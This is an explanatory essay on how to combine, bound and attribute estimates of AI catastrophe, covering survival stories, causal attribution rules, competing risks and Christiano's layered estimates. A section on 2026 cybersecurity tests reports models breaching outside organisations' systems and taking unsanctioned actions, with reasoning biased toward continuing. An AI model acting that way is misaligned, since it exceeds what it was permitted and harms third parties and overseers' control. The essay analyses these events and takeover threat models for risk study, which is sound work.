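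Because the probability of destruction is the remainder, nobody has to decide whether a terrorist or a misaligned system was responsible for it. The approach can miss catastrophes that don't require extremely powerful AI. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war over an AI race before either has built such a system. If scientific barriers would have stopped both countries from building one anyway, the formula counts that future as survival through a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they set out to describe how humanity survives AI, not every way it might fail to.

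A related objection from Vredenburgh is that a halt in technical progress may not remove the danger if it comes from the widespread use of many connected AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI that could cause extinction over hundreds of years is already powerful enough to rule out a technical plateau as they define it. Their definition answers the objection, but an estimator who takes "technical plateau" to mean only that superintelligence is never built will still give it too high a probability.

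### Ways of surviving that nobody listed

The main published objection concerns the opposite error. Dung argues that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving, in which case the formula overstates the risk. He describes a world with many superhuman AI systems whose power keeps growing, so there is no plateau. Some or all of them have goals that conflict with human ones, so alignment has failed, and some are entirely beyond human control. Humanity survives only because the systems might stop one another from taking over, but the formula would count this future as doom.

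In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they are willing to add a world of many competing systems as a fifth survival story. They agree that in principle their method gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that it overstates the risk by much. They give the example of estimating whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend might stay away for other reasons, but they argue that the estimate will usually be good because people understand fairly well why guests don't turn up.

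The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people have seen guests stay away many times and know why, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. The size of the error depends on the chance that an unlisted story would save humanity after all the listed ones had failed. If that chance is 10%, the alignment fan's 21.6% falls to 19.4%, and if it's 50%, it falls to 10.8%.

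Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that someone with no reason to favour any possibility over another should arrive at a higher P(doom) than they might expect, because of the relationships between the layers. Such a person's estimate depends heavily on how the outcomes are divided. It is 6.25% if each of the four stories has an even chance of success, but 20% if the four stories and doom are treated as five equally likely outcomes.

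### The category called "other"

A *residual category* is the "other" case that makes a list complete. If a list of routes to catastrophe omits "other catastrophes", the estimated risk will be too low. It will be too high if a list of survival stories omits "other ways of surviving". Cappelen and colleagues mention that their model could include "other survival stories", but they don't estimate how likely these are.

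Dung doesn't think adding the category solves the problem. A final story defined as "everything else in which humanity survives" always makes the list logically complete. But it improves an estimate only if the estimator has thought about the futures it covers, and by definition nobody has. Stretching an existing category fails for the same reason. If "oversight" officially includes a balance of power among AI systems, but an estimator pictures only human inspectors, the probability for oversight will still be too low.

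The residual probability, the one given to "other", is the hardest to judge because people usually estimate a risk by imagining how it would happen, and any scenario they can imagine could have its own place on the list. The right figure also depends on everything else on the list. If erosion is missing from the four routes, "other" should contain only 20 of its 40 futures, because the remaining 20 are already counted under war. The way a list is split may also influence the judgement.

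The "other" category may be large. If an author had listed only takeover when that was the single story being told, misuse, war and erosion would all have fallen under "other", making up 100 of the 200 catastrophes in the worked example. Critch and Russell guard against omissions differently, by treating Type 1, harm for which no single group is responsible, as a hedge in case the other five types are incomplete.

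Dung suggests using both kinds of list together. The survival stories give an upper bound on the risk. The routes, which he calls "destruction stories", give a lower bound if each probability is conditional on the earlier routes not having happened. Without this condition, the sum can exceed the true risk, as it does in the main example, where the simple sum is 25% and the true risk is 20%.

Suppose someone's listed routes come to 12% in this way, while the same person's survival stories leave a 22% chance of doom. If all the listed estimates are right, the gap of ten percentage points is the combined probability of the catastrophes and ways of surviving that were not listed. We can't tell from the calculation how to split the gap between them, so the true risk could lie anywhere from 12% to 22%. Dung notes that if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must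 be wrong.

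## When several routes meet in one catastrophe, which is named as the cause?

Given the same 200 catastrophes, one ranked list can assign 100 to misaligned takeover and another 70, because the 30 that involve both misuse and a takeover go to whichever cause is ranked higher. That order was arbitrary, and someone deciding whether to fund alignment research or biosecurity would want a reason for putting those 30 under one heading and not the other. An *attribution rule* provides a reason for assigning a catastrophe with several causes to one of them, or for splitting it among them.

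### Four rules applied to the same futures

Suppose that misuse comes first in all 30 of those futures, and that erosion comes first in all 20 futures with both erosion and war. Four common rules then work as follows:

- The proximate cause is the last link in the chain. The 30 futures go to takeover, and the 20 go to war.
- The initiating cause is the first link. The 30 go to misuse, and the 20 go to erosion.
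- An equal split divides each catastrophe evenly among its causes, so a future with two routes counts as half a catastrophe for each.
- A but-for cause is anything without which the catastrophe would not have happened. A catastrophe can have several, and it counts in full under each.

The last column of the table assumes that both causes were necessary in every mixed future.

| Route | Proximate cause | Initiating cause | Equal split | But-for cause |
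|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | 100 | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| Misuse | 30 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| War | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Erosion | 20 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Sum | 200 | 200 | 200 | 250 |

There are 200 catastrophes under every rule. But people who agree about all 1,000 futures could still report that misalignment causes 50%, 42.5% or 35% of the catastrophes, depending on which rule they use. The but-for shares add up to 125% because 50 of the catastrophes have two necessary causes.

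Each of the first three columns adds up correctly, but mixing figures from different columns gives the wrong total. Someone who takes the proximate figures for takeover and war and the initiating figures for misuse and erosion gets 100 + 50 + 60 + 40, which is the double-counted 250 again. The opposite choice gives 70 + 30 + 30 + 20, or 150, and leaves out every mixed future. Such mixing can easily happen when the figures come from specialists in each danger, or from surveys in which people are asked what "caused" a catastrophe without being given a rule for deciding.

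The equal split has a more general form, the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation. To calculate it, we add the routes one at a time, in every possible order, and record how many new catastrophes each one adds. A route's Shapley value is the average number it adds across all the orders. Four routes can be ordered in 24 ways. Takeover adds 100 catastrophes in the 12 orders where it comes before misuse and 70 in the 12 where it comes after, so its Shapley value is 85, the same as in the table.

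Shapley's method can also be applied to the causes of a single catastrophe, where it doesn't always give equal shares. Imagine that decades of erosion have left a society so fragile that either a limited war or a moderate pandemic would destroy it, and both happen at once. Neither would have been a catastrophe without the erosion. The three causes can be added in six orders. Erosion completes a destructive combination in the four orders where it comes second or third, while the war and the pandemic each do so in one. Erosion therefore gets two thirds, and the other two get a sixth each. An even three-way split would give the war as much weight as the erosion, although the society would have collapsed without the war.

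### How doctors choose one cause for each death

Medical statisticians face the same choice when someone dies of a complication. *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19*, a technical note from the World Health Organization (WHO), describes a patient who died after COVID-19 led to pneumonia, which led to acute respiratory distress syndrome, a failure of the lungs. The doctor writes the lung failure on the top line of the certificate, the pneumonia below it, and COVID-19, the "underlying cause", on the lowest line.

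According to WHO's *Cause of death*, the underlying cause is the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events" that led to death. For accidents and violence, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. An international conference agreed in 1948 to tabulate deaths this way. Each death has one underlying cause, so the deaths from all causes add up to the number of people who died.

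This is the initiating-cause rule, and it suits public health. Tabulating by proximate cause would put the patient's death under lung failure, together with deaths from many unrelated illnesses, and an epidemic would be hard to see in the figures. The initiating-cause rule also makes national figures comparable, provided that every country applies the same coding rules. Those are longer than the definition suggests, and the 2008 edition of WHO's coding manual includes rules for selecting a cause, rules for modifying the selection, and guidance on what counts as a "highly improbable" sequence of causes.

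The death certificate also lists the conditions that weren't selected as the underlying cause, and statisticians can analyse them separately. So a country can report how many deaths had COVID-19 as their underlying cause and how many involved pneumonia, as long as nobody adds the two counts. Someone estimating AI risk could similarly use one table to assign each catastrophe to a single route and another to count the catastrophes each route was involved in.

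For a doctor, an infection is a fairly natural place to start the chain, but AI catastrophes may have no such starting point. In the earlier example of an AI arms race, 80 of the 100 takeovers and 40 of the 50 wars happen in futures with a race. If the race set off each of them, it would be the initiating cause of 120 of the 200 catastrophes, although it isn't on the list of routes. The rule gives a definite answer only after someone has decided how far back to look.

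### Why causal shares may exceed 100%

Every figure in the but-for column correctly shows what preventing that route would achieve. Their total of 125% resembles the double counting corrected in the earlier sections, but it is wrong only if someone reads it as the number of catastrophes.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained why in 1976, with a model summarised in *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes. A *sufficient cause* is a combination of factors that together produce a disease, and each factor in it is a *component cause*. Different patients can have different combinations. A heart attack in a younger woman might involve smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man's might involve neither. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* adds that each combination must be minimal, meaning that it would not produce the disease if any one component were removed.

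In one of Rothman's examples, drinking contaminated water isn't enough on its own to cause cholera. Suppose for simplicity that every case requires both contaminated water and a lack of immunity. Clean water would then prevent every case, and so would immunity. A factor's *attributable fraction* is the share of cases that would not occur if that factor were absent. Here it is 100% for each factor, and the sum is 200% because every case could be prevented in either of two ways and is counted under both.

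In the same way, removing misaligned systems from the 1,000 futures would prevent 100 catastrophes, and ending misuse would prevent 60. Doing both would prevent 130 rather than 160, because either measure alone would prevent the 30 catastrophes that involve both. The but-for column therefore helps in choosing a first measure, but adding its figures overstates what two measures achieve together.

It is also a mistake to subtract an attributable fraction from 100% and treat the remainder as the share due to everything else. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* gives the example of breast cancer. Some reports attribute about 25% of cases to the major risk factors, and others have inferred that the remaining 75% are unexplained. But cases attributable to known factors may also have unknown causes, so the unknown factors could account for more than 75%. In the worked example,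 takeover has an attributable fraction of 50%, but removing the other three routes would prevent 130 of the 200 catastrophes, or 65%.

Published fractions can also add up to the wrong total when each is calculated separately. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula, applied to each exposure separately, gives attributable fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%. These add up to 54.2%, but the true joint figure is about 44%.

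The surplus arises because the formula assigns the baseline risk to everyone without the first exposure, even though many of them have the second. A direct count gives no surplus. With 1,000 people and a baseline risk of 1%, there would be 18 cases. Removing the first exposure would prevent 2 and removing the second would prevent 6, which add up to the 8 prevented by removing both. So a surplus in such figures doesn't prove that the causes worked together.

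### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test is probably the most widely used test of causation in injury cases, as the computer scientist Joseph Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). It has two well-known problems.

A catastrophe is overdetermined when either of two causes would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a terrorist group and a misaligned AI system shut down the world's power grids at the same moment, and society collapses. Either attack alone would have led to the collapse, so it would still have happened if only one of them had been prevented. By the but-for test, neither attack caused it.

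The other problem is preemption, where one cause acts before another can. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so she broke the bottle, but Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Likewise, if the terrorists had struck an hour before the misaligned system, they would have caused the collapse and still failed the test, because the collapse would have happened without them.

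These cases would change the table's but-for column, which assumed that both causes were necessary in all 50 mixed futures. If either cause alone would have been enough in all 50, the but-for counts fall to 70, 30, 30 and 20. They add up to 150, or 75% of the catastrophes, and the other 50 have no cause under the test. In a middle case, the first event leads to the second but would have been catastrophic anyway. For example, a pathogen attack might kill 200 million people and also give a misaligned system its chance to take over. Only the first event is then necessary, and if all 50 were like this, the counts would add up to exactly 200.

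*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses a distinction that Greenland and Robins draw in epidemiology between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. If takeover and misuse struck simultaneously in all 30 shared futures, and either alone would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, takeover would have 100 etiologic catastrophes and 70 excess ones. A perfect solution to misalignment would then prevent only the 70 excess catastrophes.

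Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of "actual causation" that handles both problems. It starts from a model: a set of variables, with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Halpern simplified the central condition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Let $x$ be the actual value of the suspected cause and $w$ the actual values of some chosen set of other variables, $W$. Write $Y(x, w)$ for the outcome that the model gives with those values, where 1 means a catastrophe and 0 means none. The condition holds if, for some other value $x'$ of the suspected cause,

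$$Y(x, w) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad Y(x', w) = 0.$$

In words, changing the suspected cause would prevent the catastrophe if the variables in $W$ were held at their actual values. The cause and the outcome must both have occurred, and the cause must have no unnecessary parts. If $W$ is empty, this is the but-for test, so everything that passes that test is still a cause.

Holding other variables fixed solves the preemption problem. When the terrorists strike first, the system's attack shuts nothing down. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the terrorists' attack, the grids stay up, so the terrorists' attack was a cause. Removing the system's attack never makes a difference, because the terrorists have already shut down the grids, so the system's attack was not a cause.

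When the two attacks are simultaneous, the cause under Halpern's modified definition is the pair. Neither attack is a cause by itself, because the other would still bring about the collapse, but removing both prevents it. For the worked example, that would mean keeping "misuse and takeover" as a separate case, as the full partition does. Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, each attack is a cause, because the test can be run with the other attack switched off.

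The verdict also depends on the model. If the model for the preemption case has variables for the two attacks and the collapse, but none for which attack shut down the grids, nothing in it distinguishes the first attack from the second. Halpern and Hitchcock point out in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) that one event may cause another in one model but not in a different one.

Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is right, and thinks the most anyone can show is that it's useful. Critics have found cases where his definition seems to go wrong. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) compares two models and finds that the Halpern–Pearl account improves on the but-for test in the first but gives the same problematic verdict as that test in the second. According to *A Computationally Feasible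 Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), later work by Sander Beckers defines a cause as a necessary member of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. This definition is close to Rothman's component cause and would count each of two simultaneous attacks as a cause.

All of these definitions require a model of how each catastrophe unfolds, not just a table of futures. Such a model is even harder for an estimator to produce than the joint probabilities in inclusion-exclusion. The definitions are more practical for a single event that investigators can examine in detail.

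### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed within a few weeks of each other that models under test had entered the systems of outside organisations. These incidents were far from catastrophes, but they raised the question of whether to attribute the harm to the AI system or to the people who ran the test. The question is hardest to answer for Anthropic and Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, configuration errors gave their models access to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agent gained access by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

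Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes exercises meant to run on a closed network. The prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a test environment provided by the testing company Irregular left the connection open. Meta reported a similar incident on 5 August. A Meta spokesperson quoted in Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said it was the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

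Anthropic's attribution changed over the following weeks. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to its task). By 31 August, it described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In a fuller assessment in September, it identified these problems as recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It still thought the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated.

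Someone using such reports to estimate how often misalignment causes harm might have counted none of the three incidents in July and all three in September. The new attribution didn't change the total number of incidents, but that total did rise in August, when Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first scan had missed.

The proximate-cause rule attributes each of the Anthropic and Meta incidents to the AI system, because its actions were the last step before the intrusion. The initiating cause seems to be the misconfigured test, which makes the operators responsible. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) includes both causes, describing a malfunction of the AI systems that was due to misconfiguration. The entry is AI-generated, comes from an incident register, and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

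But the chain could start earlier, in training. Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training environments, some of which rewarded cheating, had contributed to the incidents, although it later found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. If training made the models reckless before anyone set up the test, misalignment is the initiating cause too.

The open connection and the models' conduct both plausibly pass the but-for test. An isolated model could not have reached the outside organisations, and a model that stopped at the first good evidence that its targets were real would have done less harm or none. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately enabled internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. So such behaviour doesn't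 require a misconfiguration. In the other 34 runs the model had internet access but took no such actions, which suggests that access is a component cause in Rothman's sense and not a sufficient one.

Anthropic could also test some counterfactuals directly, which nobody can do for a historical disaster. Its researchers restarted models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This weakens the July explanation that the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead with the attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. For that model, missing information about what was permitted looks like a but-for cause of at least some of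 the harm.

Halpern distinguishes causation from blame, which also depends on what an agent knew. A false statement in the prompt could reduce the blame a model deserves without making its actions any less of a cause. It would also increase the blame on whoever could have checked the connection.

An equal split gives half of each incident to the system and half to the operators. If the developer and the testing company count as separate causes, the operators' share of the same incident rises to two thirds. Either count is defensible, because Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

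All of these accounts come from companies with a stake in which cause is named. A developer may prefer to blame a configuration error, which it can fix quickly, rather than a fault in a model it sells, and a testing company has reasons to prefer the reverse. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

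## What if one catastrophe prevents another from happening?

A person who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70. Statisticians call such causes of death *competing risks*, because the first to occur rules out the others. Similarly, if an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2050, no misaligned system can take over from humanity in 2070, even if one would otherwise have done so. Two forecasters who agree on all of this may still report different probabilities of takeover, because one counts the takeovers that the pandemic would prevent and the other doesn't.

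*Determining the Appropriate Cancer Survival Measure for a Specific Analysis*, a guide from the US National Cancer Institute's SEER statistics programme, distinguishes net measures, which exclude competing causes of death, from crude measures, which include them. For AI, the *net probability* of a route is the chance that it would end in catastrophe if no other catastrophe could happen first. Its *crude probability* is the chance that it ends in catastrophe given that another may happen first. The 2070 takeover adds to the net probability of takeover but not to the crude probability.

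Crude figures can be added because each person dies only once. In an example from SEER's *Cause Survival*, patients have a 51.4% chance of dying of cancer, a 5.5% chance of dying of something else and a 43.1% chance of surviving, for a total of 100%. Net figures don't have to add up to 100%, because each one describes a different hypothetical world.

### Two hazards over fifty years

Suppose that routes A and B would each end in extinction, and that they are independent. The *hazard rate* of a route is the rate at which it strikes in futures where nothing has struck yet. Route A has a hazard of 1% a year and route B 0.5% a year, and both stay constant for 50 years. Fifty years at 1% comes to less than 50%, because each year's risk applies only to the futures that remain. With a constant hazard $\lambda$ over $t$ years, the net probability is

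$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

This gives 39.3% for A and 22.1% for B, which sum to 61.5% before rounding.

The true total can be calculated from the sum of the hazards instead. In a short enough interval, the chance that both routes lead to catastrophe is negligible, so the chance of a first catastrophe is the chance of A plus the chance of B. *Estimation of the adjusted cause‐specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* gives the general rule that the total hazard is the sum of the hazards for each cause. Here the total hazard is 1.5% a year, so the total probability over 50 years is $1 - e^{-0.75}$, or 52.8%.

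At any moment A is twice as likely to strike as B, so A accounts for two thirds of the total. The formula for its crude probability, which *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* applies to hospital patients, is

$$\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B}\left(1 - e^{-(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)t}\right).$$

The result is 35.2% for A and 17.6% for B, and these do sum to 52.8%. The surplus of 8.7 percentage points in the net figures consists of futures in which both routes would have struck within 50 years if neither could stop the other. It grows with time:

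| Period | Net A | Net B | Sum of net | Crude A | Crude B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 4.9% | 14.4% | 9.3% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| 50 years | 39.3% | 22.1% | 61.5% | 35.2% | 17.6% | 52.8% |
| 200 years | 86.5% | 63.2% | 149.7% | 63.3% | 31.7% | 95.0% |

Estimators need to know whether their figures are net or crude before choosing how to combine them. The independence formula gives the correct 52.8% from the net figures, but from the crude figures it gives 46.6%, which is too low. Crude probabilities should be added instead, because two extinctions never happen in the same future.

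Adding only the new futures requires the chance of B given that A doesn't happen. Route A ends 352 of every 1,000 futures and B ends 176 of the other 648, so this chance is 27.1%. It differs from both B's net probability and its crude probability. It's higher than the net probability because the 648 include every future in which B struck first and kept A from happening.

A route's crude probability can fall even when the route itself has become no safer. If the hazard of B rose from 0.5% to 2% a year, the crude probability of A would drop from 35.2% to 25.9%, even though A's yearly hazard had not changed and the total probability of catastrophe had risen to 77.7%. The net probability of A would stay at 39.3%. *Measures of Cancer Survival* accordingly calls net survival a "policy-based statistic" and the crude probability of death a "patient prognosis measure". The net figure is the one to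 use for tracking whether alignment research is making takeover less likely, and the crude figure is the one to use for estimating how humanity is likely to end.

A funder can't tell from either figure alone how much preventing A would reduce the total probability of catastrophe. If A became impossible, the total would fall by 30.7 percentage points, from 52.8% to 22.1%. That is less than A's crude probability of 35.2%, because B would then happen in some of the futures where A would have happened.

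### Why first events do not reveal the net probabilities

The last calculation assumed that A and B were independent. Some assumption is needed even with perfect records of which catastrophe came first. SEER's *Relative Survival Overview*, for example, describes 32,216 patients aged 75 to 84 with colorectal cancer. Within a year of diagnosis, 6,538 had died of cancer and 2,072 of other causes. No record can show how many of those 2,072 would otherwise have died of cancer within the year, so a statistician must make an assumption about them to calculate a net probability for cancer.

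Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that the difficulty is general. He gave each organism a set of "potential survival times", one for each cause, which are the ages at which it would die if that cause were the only risk. The organism dies at the earliest of these ages, so the later ones are never observed. However the causes are related, some set of independent causes would produce exactly the same crude probabilities. The hazard of each independent cause is the rate at which the corresponding real cause kills those still alive. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly even when the assumption is false, and its net probabilities may be badly wrong.

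In his example, the chance that one potential survival time exceeds $t_1$ and the other exceeds $t_2$ is

$$e^{-\lambda t_1 - \mu t_2 - \theta t_1 t_2},$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly the causes are linked. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0.02$, the true net chance of surviving the first cause to age 10 (in arbitrary units) is 36.8%. A statistician who assumed independence would calculate 13.5%.

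Crude figures place limits on net ones. In the 50-year example, A strikes first in 352 futures, B in 176, and neither in 472. If A were impossible, B would have longer to strike in the 352. It might strike in none of them by year 50, leaving its net probability at 17.6%, or in all of them, raising it to 52.8%. If A and B are independent, B would strike in about 45 of them, giving 22.1%. Peterson (1976), in *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions*, worked out the sharp limits for any number of causes. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* describes later work that narrows the possibilities by considering all dates together, but no method of this kind gives a single answer.

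A shared cause such as an arms race would probably push the net probability of B above the figure calculated by assuming independence. If A tends to strike in futures with a race, and races also make B more likely, then the futures that would escape A if it were prevented are unusually exposed to B. Something similar may have happened with cancer and cardiovascular disease. According to *Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer*, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer in the United States was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s, while the rate for cardiovascular disease fell dramatically. The two diseases probably share causes (smoking, for instance, affects both), so some of the people who no longer died of cardiovascular disease were presumably more prone to cancer than average. This may partly explain why the cancer death rate didn't fall.

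More data can help in medicine. Heckman and Honoré's *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) established conditions under which information about other characteristics of each case overcomes Tsiatis's result. But that requires many varied cases, and there is only one human history, with no AI catastrophe in it so far. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that without past events to distinguish between models, the evidence only partly determines the probability of even a single such catastrophe. So for AI, both crude and net probabilities rest on judgement. An estimator with a view of how the routes are connected can state net probabilities directly, but a reader who has only the crude probabilities can't work out the net ones.

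It can also be unclear what a net figure has removed. Smith (2026), in *Interpreting Net Survival*, examines a standard method that subtracts the general population's death rate from that of cancer patients. The remainder reflects cancer alone only if patients run the same risk from other causes as everyone else, and they often don't. Smith cites evidence that this risk is about normal for people with colorectal cancer but more than four times normal for those with head and neck cancers. Some patients were already less healthy at diagnosis, and others die of heart failure caused by chemotherapy. Better comparison groups could correct for patients' earlier ill health but not for the chemotherapy deaths, because those would not have happened without the cancer.

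The equivalent for AI would be to estimate the risk of nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, subtract it from the total risk, and call the rest the risk of takeover. If AI made war more likely, the rest would include that added risk of war. A war fought to stop a rival from building a dangerous system raises the same difficulty as the chemotherapy deaths, because it isn't a takeover but wouldn't have happened without the fear of one.

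### What "a chance of catastrophe by 2100" might mean

Paul Christiano gave a net figure in comments on his 2023 post about the probability of doom. He thought eventual AI takeover might be 80–90% likely, "conditioned on nothing else going wrong", if people never made any effort to avoid it. Anyone who added a separate 30% for a war that ends civilisation would get more than 100%, because the 80–90% applies only to futures in which the war doesn't come first. His overall estimate for takeover was 22%, but competing risks explain at most part of the difference, since the higher figure also assumes no effort to avoid takeover and has no end date. Christiano doubted that "no effort" described a fully coherent scenario.

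Most published estimates don't state a condition like his. An unqualified "10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100" most naturally means the crude probability, the chance that it will actually happen. But an estimator who imagines one route at a time, assuming the rest of the world carries on as usual, may produce a net figure without intending to. The label "p(doom)" doesn't make clear which is meant. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things it can refer to, including the chance that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, and that we die shortly after someone builds AGI. A commenter asked where catastrophes from other sources belong, and the post's author agreed that one person might report a high figure because of bioterrorism while another assumed the figure was about AI.

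Good outcomes can also prevent a catastrophe. A hospital patient who goes home alive can no longer die in hospital, so *Target Trial Emulation Using Hospital-Based Observational Data* treats discharge as a competing event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate most other existential risks. If such a system has a 1% chance each year of arriving and ending the danger from both A and B, the total probability of catastrophe over 50 years falls from 52.8% to 42.8%, even though neither hazard has changed. Someone giving a net probability for A should therefore say whether they have excluded only other disasters, as Christiano does with "nothing else going wrong", or good outcomes as well.

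The same paper gives a reason to doubt that AI has a constant hazard. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed, and step risks, which spike during a particular transition. The paper classes the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk. If there were a 20% chance of extinction before that step and a 30% chance during it, the crude probability of extinction during the step would be 24%, because only 80% of futures would reach it. The total would be 44%, rather than the 50% obtained by adding the two chances.

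Delay changes both the risk at the step and the total risk from other causes. The paper guesses, with great uncertainty, that each extra year of alignment research lowers the risk at the step by about one percentage point. Over the same year, natural risks add only about 0.0001 percentage points, but the paper expects technologies such as synthetic biology to add far more.

### Catastrophes that do not end history

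If a catastrophe is defined as the death of at least 100 million people, another can follow it. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, which collects forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, gives the example of a nuclear catastrophe in 2030 and a bioengineered one in 2060. Both would count towards questions about what happens "by 2100", but only the nuclear one would be the first global catastrophe.

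Suppose that A and B keep their hazards of 1% and 0.5% a year but no longer cause extinction, and that neither affects the other. The net figures are now the actual chances within 50 years, 39.3% for at least one A catastrophe and 22.1% for at least one B. Both happen in 8.7% of futures, an overlap that was only hypothetical before. The chance that the first catastrophe is an A is still 35.2%, and the chance of any catastrophe is still 52.8%. The average number of catastrophes per future is 0.75, which isn't a probability because it counts every catastrophe in futures that have several.

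In practice the first catastrophe would probably change the chance of the second. Medical statisticians use an "illness-death" model for such cases, in which a patient can fall ill and then die, or die without falling ill. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* contrasts this model with the one for competing risks. Suppose B is a war that wrecks the institutions that keep AI under control, and so triples the hazard of A. The chance of at least one A within 50 years rises from 39.3% to 44.5%. If the war instead destroyed the chip factories and halted AI development for the rest of the period, the chance would fall from 39.3% to 35.2%. In both cases the chance of at least one catastrophe of either kind remains 52.8%, because the war changes the hazard of A only after a catastrophe has happened.

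To give probabilities that can be added, forecasters should answer "What will the first catastrophe be, if there is one by 2100?" rather than "Will this type of catastrophe happen by 2100?". They also need a date for each catastrophe, which is easier to give for a war than for the gradual decay of institutions. If institutions decay from 2040, a war kills 100 million people in 2060, and deaths from the decay reach 100 million in 2070, either catastrophe could be counted as the first. Dating each one from the day it meets the definition would make the war the first.

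## How do individual authors and risk models handle overlap?

In 2023, Paul Christiano published three headline estimates:

- A 22% chance of an AI takeover.
- A 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.
- A 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years.

Christiano's three figures add up to 88%, but he didn't add them. Adding them would nearly double his estimate of the danger, because the third figure already includes the futures counted in the first two.

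### Christiano's layers

Each of Christiano's headline figures is a sum of smaller ones. The 22% for takeover is 15% for takeover by systems that humans build plus 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that AI builds. The 20% for mass death is 11% from takeovers plus 9% from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. The 46% for a ruined future is the 22% for takeover, plus the 9% for mass death without a takeover, plus 15% for ruining the future in other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

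In a new set of 1,000 futures, his figures work out as follows:

| What happens | Futures | Headline figures that include it | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | 110 | 3 | 330 |
| Takeover, and most humans survive | 110 | 2 | 220 |
| Most humans die without a takeover | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| The future is ruined in some other way | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| All bad futures | 460 | | 880 |

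Christiano's sum, 22% + 9% + 15%, avoids double counting because the second and third figures exclude outcomes already counted. He calls the 9% an "additional" extinction probability, and the 15% covers only futures ruined "in some other way". A takeover that also kills most people is therefore counted only once, in the 22% for takeover.

The 22% and the 9% could still overlap in a few cases. The 9% covers people who die "for non-takeover reasons", which doesn't rule out a takeover in the same future. If a war killed most of humanity and an AI system then took control of the survivors, that future would belong under both figures. Christiano uses the same 9% in both of his sums, so presumably he either thought such futures too rare to matter or didn't consider them.

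Christiano also explained in the comments that "most humans" meant more than half. A world that lost 60% of its people might recover and so avoid an irreversibly ruined future. He had assumed that, without a takeover, the chance of most humans dying was about the same as the chance of extinction, and acknowledged that this was imprecise.

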